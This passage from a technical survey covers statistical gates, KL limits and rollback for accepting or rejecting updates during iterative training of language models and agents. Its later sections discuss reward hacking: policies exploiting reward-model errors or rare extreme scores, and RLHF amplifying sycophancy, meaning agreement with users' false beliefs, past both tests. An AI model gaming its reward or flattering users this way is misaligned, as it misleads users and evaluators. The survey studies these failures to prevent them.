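Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on edits to a skill document, a set of written instructions that an AI agent follows. The model's weights stayed frozen. They compared SAGE with an ordinary gate that accepts any rise in the average score, using the same optimiser and the same number of proposed edits for each. Across five benchmarks and four models, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved items under SAGE in 19 of 20 settings and an equal share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE cut that share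 from 36.5 per cent to zero on a mathematics benchmark and from 42.8 per cent to zero on office tasks.

The final scores are better evidence than the loss rates, because SAGE selects directly for few losses. SAGE achieved the highest final score in all 20 settings, averaging 8.73 points above the ordinary gate. A version with the paired criterion but no significance test gained 6.20 of those points, and adding the test gained the other 2.53. Most of the benefit therefore came from the paired criterion, which gives losses more attention. The significance test consistently improved scores, but the size of its contribution is less certain because the reported scores have no error bars.

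SAGE controls the chance of error for one comparison between two fixed versions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it reuses its validation items and does not control errors over a whole run. It also requires each item to be marked right or wrong. Scores from a reward model would need a different paired test that accounts for the size of each difference.

### Controlling false acceptances over many rounds

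A gate designed to prevent even one false acceptance over a long run may accept almost nothing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a method with a less demanding goal, called TRUST. It limits the expected proportion of accepted updates whose true score is lower than the incumbent's by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. In the notation of the two-part rule, this resembles an improvement threshold of $-\varepsilon$, because TRUST tests whether any loss is smaller than the margin.

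TRUST accumulates evidence one test item at a time, like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the candidate is acceptable. If $D$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on an item, let $Y = (1+D)/2$ and $u = (1-\varepsilon)/2$. Each item multiplies the stake by

$$1 + \eta\,\frac{Y-u}{u}$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the candidate's true loss is $\varepsilon$ or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. TRUST can check after every item and accept as soon as the stake reaches this level, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary significance test would raise the error rate.

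With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a win multiplies the stake by 1.61, a loss by 0.5 and a tie by 1.06. Ties count as favourable evidence because a candidate that keeps matching the incumbent is unlikely to be 10 points worse. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the stake must reach 20, so a candidate that tied on every item would pass after 56 items without showing any improvement.

The error level for each round depends on the earlier rounds. Suppose developers allow 30 per cent of accepted updates to be unacceptable and plan 30 rounds. If they spread this budget evenly, the first round gets $\alpha = 0.01$. After four acceptances, the level rises to 0.05, because one mistake among five accepted updates is a smaller proportion than one out of one. TRUST also has a language model read the history and assign more of the budget to promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model's judgements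 are wrong.

TRUST reuses test items, so it raises $u$ when an item may have appeared in an earlier round. Gao and colleagues assume the size of this correction and have no way to determine the right one from data. In the main experiments, the guarantee holds only if a candidate that is truly 10 points worse still appears at least 8 points worse on reused items.

Their experiments edited the prompts, memory, routing and workflow around a language model, again without changing its weights. They used three benchmarks for question answering and programming and two models, with 30 rounds and five runs in each of the six settings. The table averages the results over those settings:

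| Gate | Final gain | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE, which controls error within each round | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% |

The fall from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent was measured and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem covers only accepted updates that lose at least 10 points, and limits them to at most 30 per cent of acceptances. The 2.78 per cent includes every accepted update that failed to improve the score and is still far below that limit, which suggests that the bound was very conservative in these experiments.

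TRUST rejected about 86 per cent of the candidates that would have improved the score, yet it finished with roughly the same gain as the gate that accepted any higher score. The difference of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the simpler gate did better in two of the six settings. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the simpler gate.

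Two versions of SGM, a gate that limits the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run, were too strict to be useful. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs. The 200 validation items per benchmark were rarely enough data to accept an update under that limit.

The margin in TRUST allows losses to accumulate. Three accepted updates could each lose 9 points, for a total loss of 27, without any of them counting as unacceptable. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each update with a fixed earlier model, just as a KL limit measured from a fixed anchor restricts gradual drift.

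The calculations behind SAGE and TRUST need only paired scores, so developers could apply them to candidates from preference training, but it is unknown whether they would get similar results. Rejecting a prompt edit wastes little work, and the agent can propose another almost immediately. Rejecting a trained model wastes a training run, so a gate that rejects 86 per cent of real improvements could be far more wasteful in preference training.

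## Combining the KL limit and the score threshold

Shrinking a candidate to meet the KL limit changes its score, so the order of the two tests matters when a gate uses both. After a rejection, the developers return to the incumbent that produced the rejected candidate, and they need a plan for the next attempt.

### The full procedure

Before training starts, the developers choose the KL limit $\delta$, the improvement threshold $\tau$ and the smallest scale $\alpha_{\min}$ to which they will shrink an update. One round then has seven steps:

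1. Save the incumbent's weights, the optimiser state and the reference policy.
2. Generate responses from the incumbent, collect preferences and train a candidate.
3. Measure the candidate's KL divergence from the reference policy on a fixed set of prompts.
4. If the divergence exceeds $\delta$, shrink the update towards the incumbent and measure again. If every scale down to $\alpha_{\min}$ fails, go to step 7.
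5. Score the resulting model and the incumbent on the same held-out prompts.
6. If the gain is at least $\tau$, make the model the new incumbent, refresh the reference if the scheme requires it, and start the next round.
7. If the model fails either test, restore everything saved in step 1, record the failure, and change something before trying again.

The KL test comes first because it may change the model, and a score measured before the change would no longer apply. It also needs no human judges.

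### An invented run

Suppose the KL limit is 0.05 nats per token and the score threshold is 1 point on a 100-point evaluation. The reference is the current policy, so it changes after each accepted update.

| Round | Model | KL divergence | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full update | 0.03 | +1.8 | Accept |
| 2 | Full update | 0.20 | +4.0 | Shrink by half |
| 2 | Half update | 0.05 | +2.2 | Accept |
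| 3 | Full update | 0.02 | +0.3 | Reject and roll back |

The procedure would not normally score the full update in round 2, but the table includes its gain for comparison. The developers gave up 1.8 measured points by enforcing the limit. That may not have been a real loss if the score came from a reward model trained on the incumbent's responses, because the larger gain would then be less reliable than the smaller one.

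In round 3, the candidate was well within the KL limit, but its score improved too little. A gate with only a KL limit would have accepted it.

After the first two rounds, the policy's KL from the original model is about 0.08 nats per token if the updates point in unrelated directions, and 0.16 if they point in the same direction. Only a limit on the total KL from the original model would restrict this drift.

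The example applies the threshold to the measured gain. If the gate instead used the lower confidence bound from the previous section, with a standard error of 0.5 points, the round 1 candidate would narrowly fail with a bound of 0.98 points. The half update in round 2 would still pass, with a bound of 1.38 points.

### Shrinking the update

To shrink an update, the developers keep only a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight change:

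$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\mathrm{inc}} + \alpha(\theta_{\mathrm{cand}} - \theta_{\mathrm{inc}})$$

With LoRA, this means multiplying the adapter by $\alpha$. LoGRA's scaling rule, $\sqrt{\delta/D}$, gives a good first guess for $\alpha$, where $D$ is the divergence of the full update. In round 2 this gives $\sqrt{0.05/0.20} = 0.5$. A gate has to check the result on new responses from the shrunk model, because the quadratic approximation behind the rule can be inaccurate over a whole round of training.

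The rule also assumes that the reference is the incumbent. Suppose that, as before, each policy outputs a normally distributed number with a variance of 1. The original model has a mean of 0, the incumbent 0.3 and the candidate 0.5, and the limit is 0.05 nats from the original model. The candidate's divergence is 0.125 nats, so the rule gives a scale of 0.63. At that scale, the mean is 0.43 and the divergence is 0.09 nats, which is still too high. Only scales below about 0.08 satisfy the limit, because the incumbent is already 0.045 nats from the original model.

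The shrunk model needs its own score because gains don't shrink in proportion to the update. Suppose the incumbent assigns a probability of 0.27 to the correct answer to a question and 0.73 to a wrong answer. The full update raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.62, but half of that change in the logits raises it only to 0.44. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it answers correctly after the full update but not after the half update. An evaluation made up of such questions would show a large gain at full scale and none at half.

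Shrinking an update can also turn a loss in reward into a gain. In the earlier example with responses that open with "Yes" or "No", the full step lowered the average reward by 0.078, while 5 per cent of that step raised it slightly. Developers might therefore try several scales and keep the best, but they would then need fresh prompts for the final decision, because each extra scale is another chance for a lucky score. Choosing the scale by KL alone and scoring once avoids this problem.

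### Restoring the training state

Restoring only the weights does not fully undo an update, because optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which still affect later steps. In *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, Barak Or (2026) treats the weights and the optimiser's stored values as one state that a rollback must restore.

If developers undo a faulty update but keep Adam's running averages, the fault still affects later steps. Suppose a single weight's gradient is always 1, except for one faulty gradient of 300, and Adam uses its usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. After the developers undo the faulty step, the next step is about 2.9 times its normal length because the average gradient still contains the fault. The fault fades much more slowly from the average of the squared gradients, so after 50 steps the updates are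 only about an eighth of their normal length.

Shrinking an update causes a related problem. The optimiser's averages were accumulated while training the full candidate, so no saved state matches the half update. The simplest solution is to reset the optimiser at the start of every round.

The gate in Or's paper checks each training step on 16 held-out examples. It rejects the step if the loss on those examples exceeds a moving average of earlier accepted losses by more than a tolerance. After a rejection, it leaves the average unchanged so a bad candidate cannot make the next test easier. However, a moving average lags behind an improving model. If the average is 1.2 and the incumbent's loss is 1.0, a candidate with a loss of 1.1 passes even with zero tolerance. Comparing the candidate directly with the incumbent avoids this.

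The experiments trained a small image classifier and a character-level language model for 250 steps, with 20 random seeds, and multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps starting at step 120. With the gate, the loss rose less and training recovered sooner than without it. However, the failure was artificial and very obvious, and the manuscript has not passed peer review. The experiments also don't compare full rollback with restoring the weights alone.

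After a rollback, the developers should keep the preference labels on the incumbent's responses, which are still useful because the incumbent is still the current policy. They should also keep the record of the failed attempt and count its evaluation towards their allowance for false acceptances.

### Changing the next attempt

If the developers restore the complete state and repeat training with the same data, settings and random seed, they will get almost the same candidate. A new seed changes the order of the data but leaves the average direction of the update much the same. If the labels favour flattery, for example, the model will learn to flatter whichever seed is used. Each repeat also makes it more likely that a candidate with no real improvement will pass the score test by luck.

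Developers can use the measurements from a failed attempt to decide what to change. In round 3 of the invented run, the candidate's divergence was less than half the KL limit and its score rose by 0.3 points, so longer training or more data might help. If the score had fallen by 2 points at the same divergence, longer training would probably lower it further, and the developers should inspect the labels and the reward model. If no permitted scale met the KL limit, they could reduce the learning rate or the number of steps.

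*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) shows that the length of a training round can matter more than the decision to accept or reject the update at the end. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and a reward for passing code. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 per cent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Constraints modelled on KL penalties and elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights that matter for earlier learning, did not prevent the collapse.

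Lin then divided training into ten rounds of 20 steps and compared two ways to control it. One was a gate between rounds that used a record of earlier results to decide what to keep and what to roll back. The other kept the best checkpoint from within each round and set the next round's length to the step where that peak occurred, plus three. The table gives the final success rates:

| Control | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
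|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Gate between rounds | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Best checkpoint and adjusted length | 8.2% | 22.2% |

On the larger model, performance typically began to collapse around step 17 of 20, so a gate applied at the end of the round could act only after the collapse had begun. The second method saved the model from before the collapse. The evidence is limited because that result comes from three runs, and its confidence interval of 14.1 to 28.0 per cent includes the 20.7 per cent achieved by switching to GRPO without any extra control. Still, a gate needs checkpoints saved during the round to recover a good model from a round that ended badly. Picking the best checkpoint is another selection on noisy scores, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test.

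### STABLE: three gates for factual edits

Hoy and Celik's STABLE implements the shrinking step, though for factual edits. A model writes its own training material for a new item, and a training run turns it into a LoRA update. Before merging the update, a gate measures forgetting on "anchor" questions about the items the model learned earlier. The user chooses one of three measures:

- The accuracy gate measures the fall in correct answers to the anchor questions, with another language model as the marker.
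- The confidence gate measures the rise in the average number of bits per token that the model needs to encode its own answers. A rise of 0.08 bits means that the model gives its tokens about 95 per cent of their former probability, by geometric mean.
- The KL gate measures the divergence of the updated model from the model before the merge.

If the full update exceeds the budget, the gate uses a binary search to try up to five scales between 0.1 and 1. It then re-evaluates the shrunk model on the chosen measure only, so the accuracy gate checks the shrunk model's accuracy but the KL gate never does.

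The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and 12 runs per setting. Each run drew eight items at random from a question-answering dataset and learned them one after another. The first edit had no earlier items to protect, which leaves 84 gated edits per setting. Hoy and Celik add up the changes in accuracy over the eight items. The next table divides their totals by eight to give the average change from the starting model:

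| Gate | Budget | Average change in accuracy | Final KL from starting model (bits per token) | Edits shrunk | Edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 points | +5.0 points | 1.39 | 41 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 10 points | +4.1 points | 1.46 | 33 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits | +2.7 points | 1.35 | 50 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits | +1.8 points | 1.84 | 59 | 2 |
| KL | 0.7 bits | +1.9 points | 1.56 | 15 | 9 |
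| KL | 0.5 bits | −2.5 points | 1.46 | 25 | 17 |

The paper's main results use only the better of two evaluations for each gate. The paper says both were run under identical conditions, but according to the appendix they had different budgets. Its headline improvement of 40 per cent for the accuracy gate is the sum over eight items, an average of 5 points per item.

The better accuracy gate came first with 38.5 per cent, compared with 34.5 for the better KL gate, at a similar final divergence. This fits the argument that KL doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, but the lead is uncertain. If the reported errors are independent, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 3.7 points. The true standard error may be smaller, because the gates seem to have been tested on mostly the same items.

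The design of the comparison also favours the accuracy gate, because edits are merged based on questions about earlier items and the final evaluation covers the same items. An evaluation on unrelated abilities might have produced a different ranking.

In this test, tightening the KL limit from 0.7 to 0.5 bits almost doubled the rejections and lowered the final accuracy, but reduced the total divergence only slightly. The total divergence was two to three times the limit in both cases, because the gate measured each merge's divergence from the latest model.

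The KL gate shrank few edits and rejected many of the rest. This is surprising because scaling an update to a tenth of its size should reduce its KL about a hundredfold. Either the quadratic rule behind that estimate failed badly for these edits or the measurements were unreliable. Hoy and Celik report that a single token with almost no probability under the reference could produce an enormous KL estimate, and they removed such outliers from their published KL averages. A live gate can't remove outliers as easily, because an extreme value may reflect a real and dangerous change.

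No setting in the table merged edits without a gate, so the experiment compares gates with one another but doesn't show how much forgetting any of them prevented.

### MIPU: rejecting updates that don't survive deployment

Liang and colleagues tested rollback more directly with Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU). This method addresses the mismatch between the training engine, which computes the updates, and the inference engine, which generates responses quickly, often with low-precision arithmetic. Users get responses from the inference engine, so an update that improves the policy only in the training engine doesn't help them.

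Let $\pi_k$ be the training engine's policy after $k$ updates and $\mu_k$ the inference engine's. The improvement that users see is

$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k)\big]$$

MIPU treats the two brackets separately. The first is what the candidate gains or loses when it moves to the inference engine. The second is the gain that training tries to produce, measured relative to the policy that generated the samples.

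To produce better candidates, it multiplies each token's contribution to the GRPO objective by $\pi_k/\mu_k$, capped at 2. This corrects for the responses being generated by $\mu_k$ rather than $\pi_k$. The usual clipping still applies only to the change from $\pi_k$. Clipping the combined ratio worked poorly because the mismatch between $\pi_k$ and $\mu_k$ alone often pushed the ratio outside the permitted interval and blocked learning.

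The gate then estimates the first bracket. It copies the candidate to the inference engine, generates several responses to each of a batch of validation prompts, and computes

$$\hat{T} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i \hat{A}_i$$

Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the response's reward relative to other responses to the same prompt, and $\rho_i$ is the geometric mean of its token ratios $\pi_{k+1}/\mu_{k+1}$. The gate accepts the candidate if $\hat{T} \ge -c$, where $c$ is a tolerance. Otherwise, it restores the weights, the optimiser state and the inference engine's copy of the model.

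Suppose a prompt has one correct response with an advantage of 1 and one wrong response with an advantage of −1. If the training engine makes the correct response's tokens 1 per cent more likely than the inference engine does, and the wrong response's tokens 1 per cent less likely, then

$$\hat{T} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.01 - 0.99) = -0.01$$

The candidate looks better in training than it will be in use, and the gate rejects it with a tolerance of 0.001. If the two engines agree exactly, $\hat{T}$ is zero.

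The value would also be zero if the candidate were much worse than the incumbent in both engines. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the overall level of performance, so a prompt with two correct responses out of eight and one with six out of eight both have an average advantage of zero. The test is therefore not an improvement threshold, though the gate already has scored responses from the candidate and could compare them with the incumbent's. It isn't a KL limit either, because $\hat{T}$ depends on both how much the engines disagree and which responses they disagree about. In LoGRA, Zhang and colleagues handle the same mismatch with something closer to a KL limit, subtracting the measured gap between the engines from each update's KL allowance, up to half of the allowance.

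Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. To make the mismatch large, they generated responses with 8-bit arithmetic. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.42% |
| GRPO with the gate | 62.81% |
| GRPO with corrected updates | 65.36% |
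| Corrected updates and the gate | 66.71% |

The gate alone scored lower than ordinary GRPO. It prevented GRPO's collapse later in training, but it couldn't improve the candidate updates, and it rejected about 70 per cent of them in the first 500 steps. When applied to corrected updates, the gate added 1.35 points. The full method also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50.86 to 53.97 per cent and remained stable.

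These differences have no error bars, and nearly all of the gate's 1.61-point deficit comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy fell from 82.5 to 75 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, the gate alone roughly matched GRPO. So the result is weak evidence that the gate did harm, but it doesn't suggest that the gate alone improved accuracy.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the test carries useful information. A gate that rejects most updates also slows training, which could by itself prevent a collapse. The experiment therefore compared the MIPU gate with one that rejected candidates at random. In the period compared, the random gate rejected 67.0 per cent of candidates and the MIPU gate 53.5 per cent. Training still collapsed with the random gate but stayed stable with the MIPU gate, so fewer updates alone did not explain the stability.

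They also varied the tolerance $c$. A positive $c$ permits small estimated losses, zero permits none, and a negative $c$ requires an estimated gain from moving to the inference engine. Stricter settings slowed learning and led to lower final scores. The estimate $\hat{T}$ started low and rose during training, so a strict gate rejected many useful early candidates. With the strictest setting, the gate rejected almost every candidate after about 280 steps.

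The form of the test probably contributed to this deadlock. MIPU compares $\hat{T}$ with a fixed number, and one small update can change $\hat{T}$ only slightly. If the incumbent would fail the test, most candidates trained from it will too, even on new data. A test that compared the candidate's gap with the incumbent's would allow gradual progress. Liang and colleagues instead started with a looser tolerance. For the larger model, they lowered $c$ from 0.001 to zero over the first 100 steps.

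### The closest tests on preference data

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) comes closest to using both tests on preference data. Its method, ComPO, learns from pairs of responses that the reference model finds almost equally likely. It makes many small random changes to the weights and checks whether each one makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected responses less likely. It then combines the results into an update direction.

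The basic online version has a true KL gate. It takes one step of fixed length, computes the candidate's KL divergence from a fixed reference, and keeps the old policy if the divergence exceeds the limit. After a rejection, it draws new random changes rather than shrinking the step, so the next attempt has a different direction even though the policy and data are the same. Chen and colleagues prove that this version never exceeds the KL limit, provided it can compute the divergence exactly.

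The practical version weakens the KL test and adds a second test. Before taking the step, the method estimates the average log-ratio per token on responses from the current policy. If the estimate $\hat{d}$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the method divides the step length by $1 + \rho(\hat{d} - t)$, where $\rho$ is now the strength of the damping. With $\rho = 10$ and an excess of 0.1, the step is half as long. This damping never rejects a candidate or enforces a limit. The second test skips the update if too few of the random changes helped, and the required share in the offline experiments was 20 per cent.

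That second test resembles an improvement threshold, but it evaluates trial changes around the current policy on the training pairs, rather than scoring the finished candidate on new prompts. The offline experiments used this test without KL control, with mixed results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding ComPO after DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.9 to 35.8 per cent. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 14.2 to 10.5 per cent. Since ComPO also added training on new pairs, neither result isolates the effect of the test.

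SELFWRITE, the method in which a model programs edits to its own weights, combines a limit on movement with a score test on the finished candidate. Zhang and Li allow an edit to change each weight matrix by at most 10 per cent of its size, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). They also limit the edit's rank to 64. Only edits that pass these checks go on to the score test. But a limit on weights is a poor substitute for a KL limit. The method also keeps a searchable record of failed edits for the next attempt to learn from.

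The studies each cover part of the two-part rule:

| Study | Limit on movement | Test of performance | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and Celik | KL, in one of three gates | Limit on accuracy loss, in another gate | Factual edits |
| Liang and colleagues | None in the gate | Estimated loss between engines | Mathematics with verifiable answers |
| Zhang and Li | Size and rank of the weight change | Any gain over the incumbent | Weight edits for mathematics |
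| Chen and colleagues, basic version | KL | None | Preference pairs, in theory |
| Chen and colleagues, practical version | Shorter steps, with no fixed limit | Share of trial changes that help | Preference pairs |
| Lin | None in the gate | Success rate within and between rounds | Programming with verifiable answers |

None of them applies both a KL limit and a minimum score gain to the same finished candidate in preference training, and no published experiment appears to do so. A useful experiment would compare four versions of iterative training with the same preference data and total computation: no gate, a KL limit alone, a score threshold alone, and both. The total would include computation spent on rejected candidates. The experiment would also need a random gate with the same rejection rate, as in the MIPU experiment, because a benefit from the combined rule might otherwise come only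 from making fewer updates.

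## Regressions that pass the gate

A candidate can stay within the KL limit, beat the improvement threshold and still be worse than the incumbent. The score may reward the wrong thing, or an average may hide the loss of one ability. A gate can also run too late, after training has ruined a good model.

### The rise and fall of true quality

When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, true quality often rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with a large reward model, whose score they treated as the truth and called the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold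 score.

They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-$n$ leaves the weights alone, but its output still diverges from the original policy's by $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

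Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. The curves imply that the following shares of the peak gain remain at other divergences:

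| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

With PPO, setting the KL limit four times too low loses 15 per cent of the possible gain, while setting it four times too high loses 39 per cent. It is therefore safer to set the limit too low than too high.

A score test that uses the training reward model can't identify the KL at which true quality peaks, because the model's score is still rising when true quality starts to fall. Developers need a separate judge, such as people comparing responses, to find that peak and set the KL limit. They also need to repeat this for each training method, because PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ during both the improvement in quality and the later decline. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost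 the same KL.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model between rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and every new reward model is as good as the first, the final gold score is

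$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that gain and five rounds about 2.6 times, with each extra round adding less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support the gold score's rise and fall more than any exact formula. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline.

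An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is wrong by the same constant for every response, which does no harm when used for selection because it still ranks responses correctly. The paper also cites an analysis in which true quality can fall from the start, in which case even a small KL limit lets through a worse policy.

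### How far the preference data can take a policy

More preference data makes a reward model more reliable, so it should allow a larger KL limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much larger in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ nats per response, no policy can gain more than

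$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support a KL limit of up to 7.1 nats and 300,000 support 13.3. Five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37 per cent. Moving the policy beyond those limits can't improve it further and may lead to over-optimisation.

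To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score and $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to show which fits better. In comparison, $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3 per cent.

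These experiments support the claim that the peak score grows slowly, but they're weaker evidence for the recommended KL limit. The curves were fitted to the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, and best-of-$n$ sampling went no further than 8.0 nats. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one. Since PPO uses more KL for the same gain, a limit based on these results could be too tight for it.

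### Rare responses with extreme scores

A small KL limit can fail completely if a few responses receive extremely high scores by mistake. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

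Suppose the reference policy gives a response scoring at least $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. One response in a trillion then scores a million or more, and the average score of such responses is two million. Now suppose a candidate makes all of these responses more likely by the same factor, so that they appear once in every ten thousand responses. This raises the average score by about 200, but the candidate's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0017 nats. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change average quality, so almost all of the gain is error in the score.

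The theorem shows only that these policies exist, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely. Such error inflates the measured gain, as in the optimiser's curse, but doesn't make true quality fall. A rise and fall like the one in the PPO experiments must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

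Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both seem to be light-tailed. Scores for ordinary Llama 2 responses looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This kind of exploit would therefore gain little against these models, but other reward sources could have heavier tails.

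Bounding the reward prevents unlimited gains. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, or about 0.03 at 0.0017 nats. Win rates are also bounded, because one extraordinary response can win only one comparison. A measured gain within these limits can still occur without any real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that capping KL alone doesn't solve the problem. A policy at the cap can keep raising its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, while giving up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit. They give an informal example of this but no proof.

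### Rewarding agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy shows how an ordinary bias in human preferences can pass both tests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as agreement with a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the probability of agreement changes by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

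where $Z$ is again the normalising constant and $\beta$ the KL penalty weight. Agreement therefore increases exactly when it goes together with a larger $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's responses.

Even a slight bias toward agreement in human preferences can cause a regression that passes the gate. If people prefer an agreeing response to a correct one 52.5 per cent of the time, the agreeing response has a reward 0.1 higher under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reference agrees 30 per cent of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy agrees 54 per cent of the time, and the divergence on these prompts is 0.12 nats. If these prompts make up 5 per cent of the test set and nothing else changes, the average divergence is 0.006 nats. The reward also rises, so the candidate can pass both the KL limit and the score test.

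Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a false suggestion from the user to factual questions, then instructed a model to write 64 responses to each prompt that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

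Agreement can also change direction during training. With a large $\beta$, whether it rises or falls depends on the average rewards of agreeing and non-agreeing responses. With a small $\beta$, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Repeated rounds with a refreshed reference act like a smaller $\beta$, so agreement could fall in early rounds and rise in later ones.

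The proposed correction starts with the requirement that the new policy agree no more often than the reference. Among all policies that satisfy it, Shapira and colleagues find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. Developers can obtain this policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

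Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's agreeing and correcting responses. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and agreement stays at 30 per cent. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses within either group, so the policy can still learn to write better corrections.

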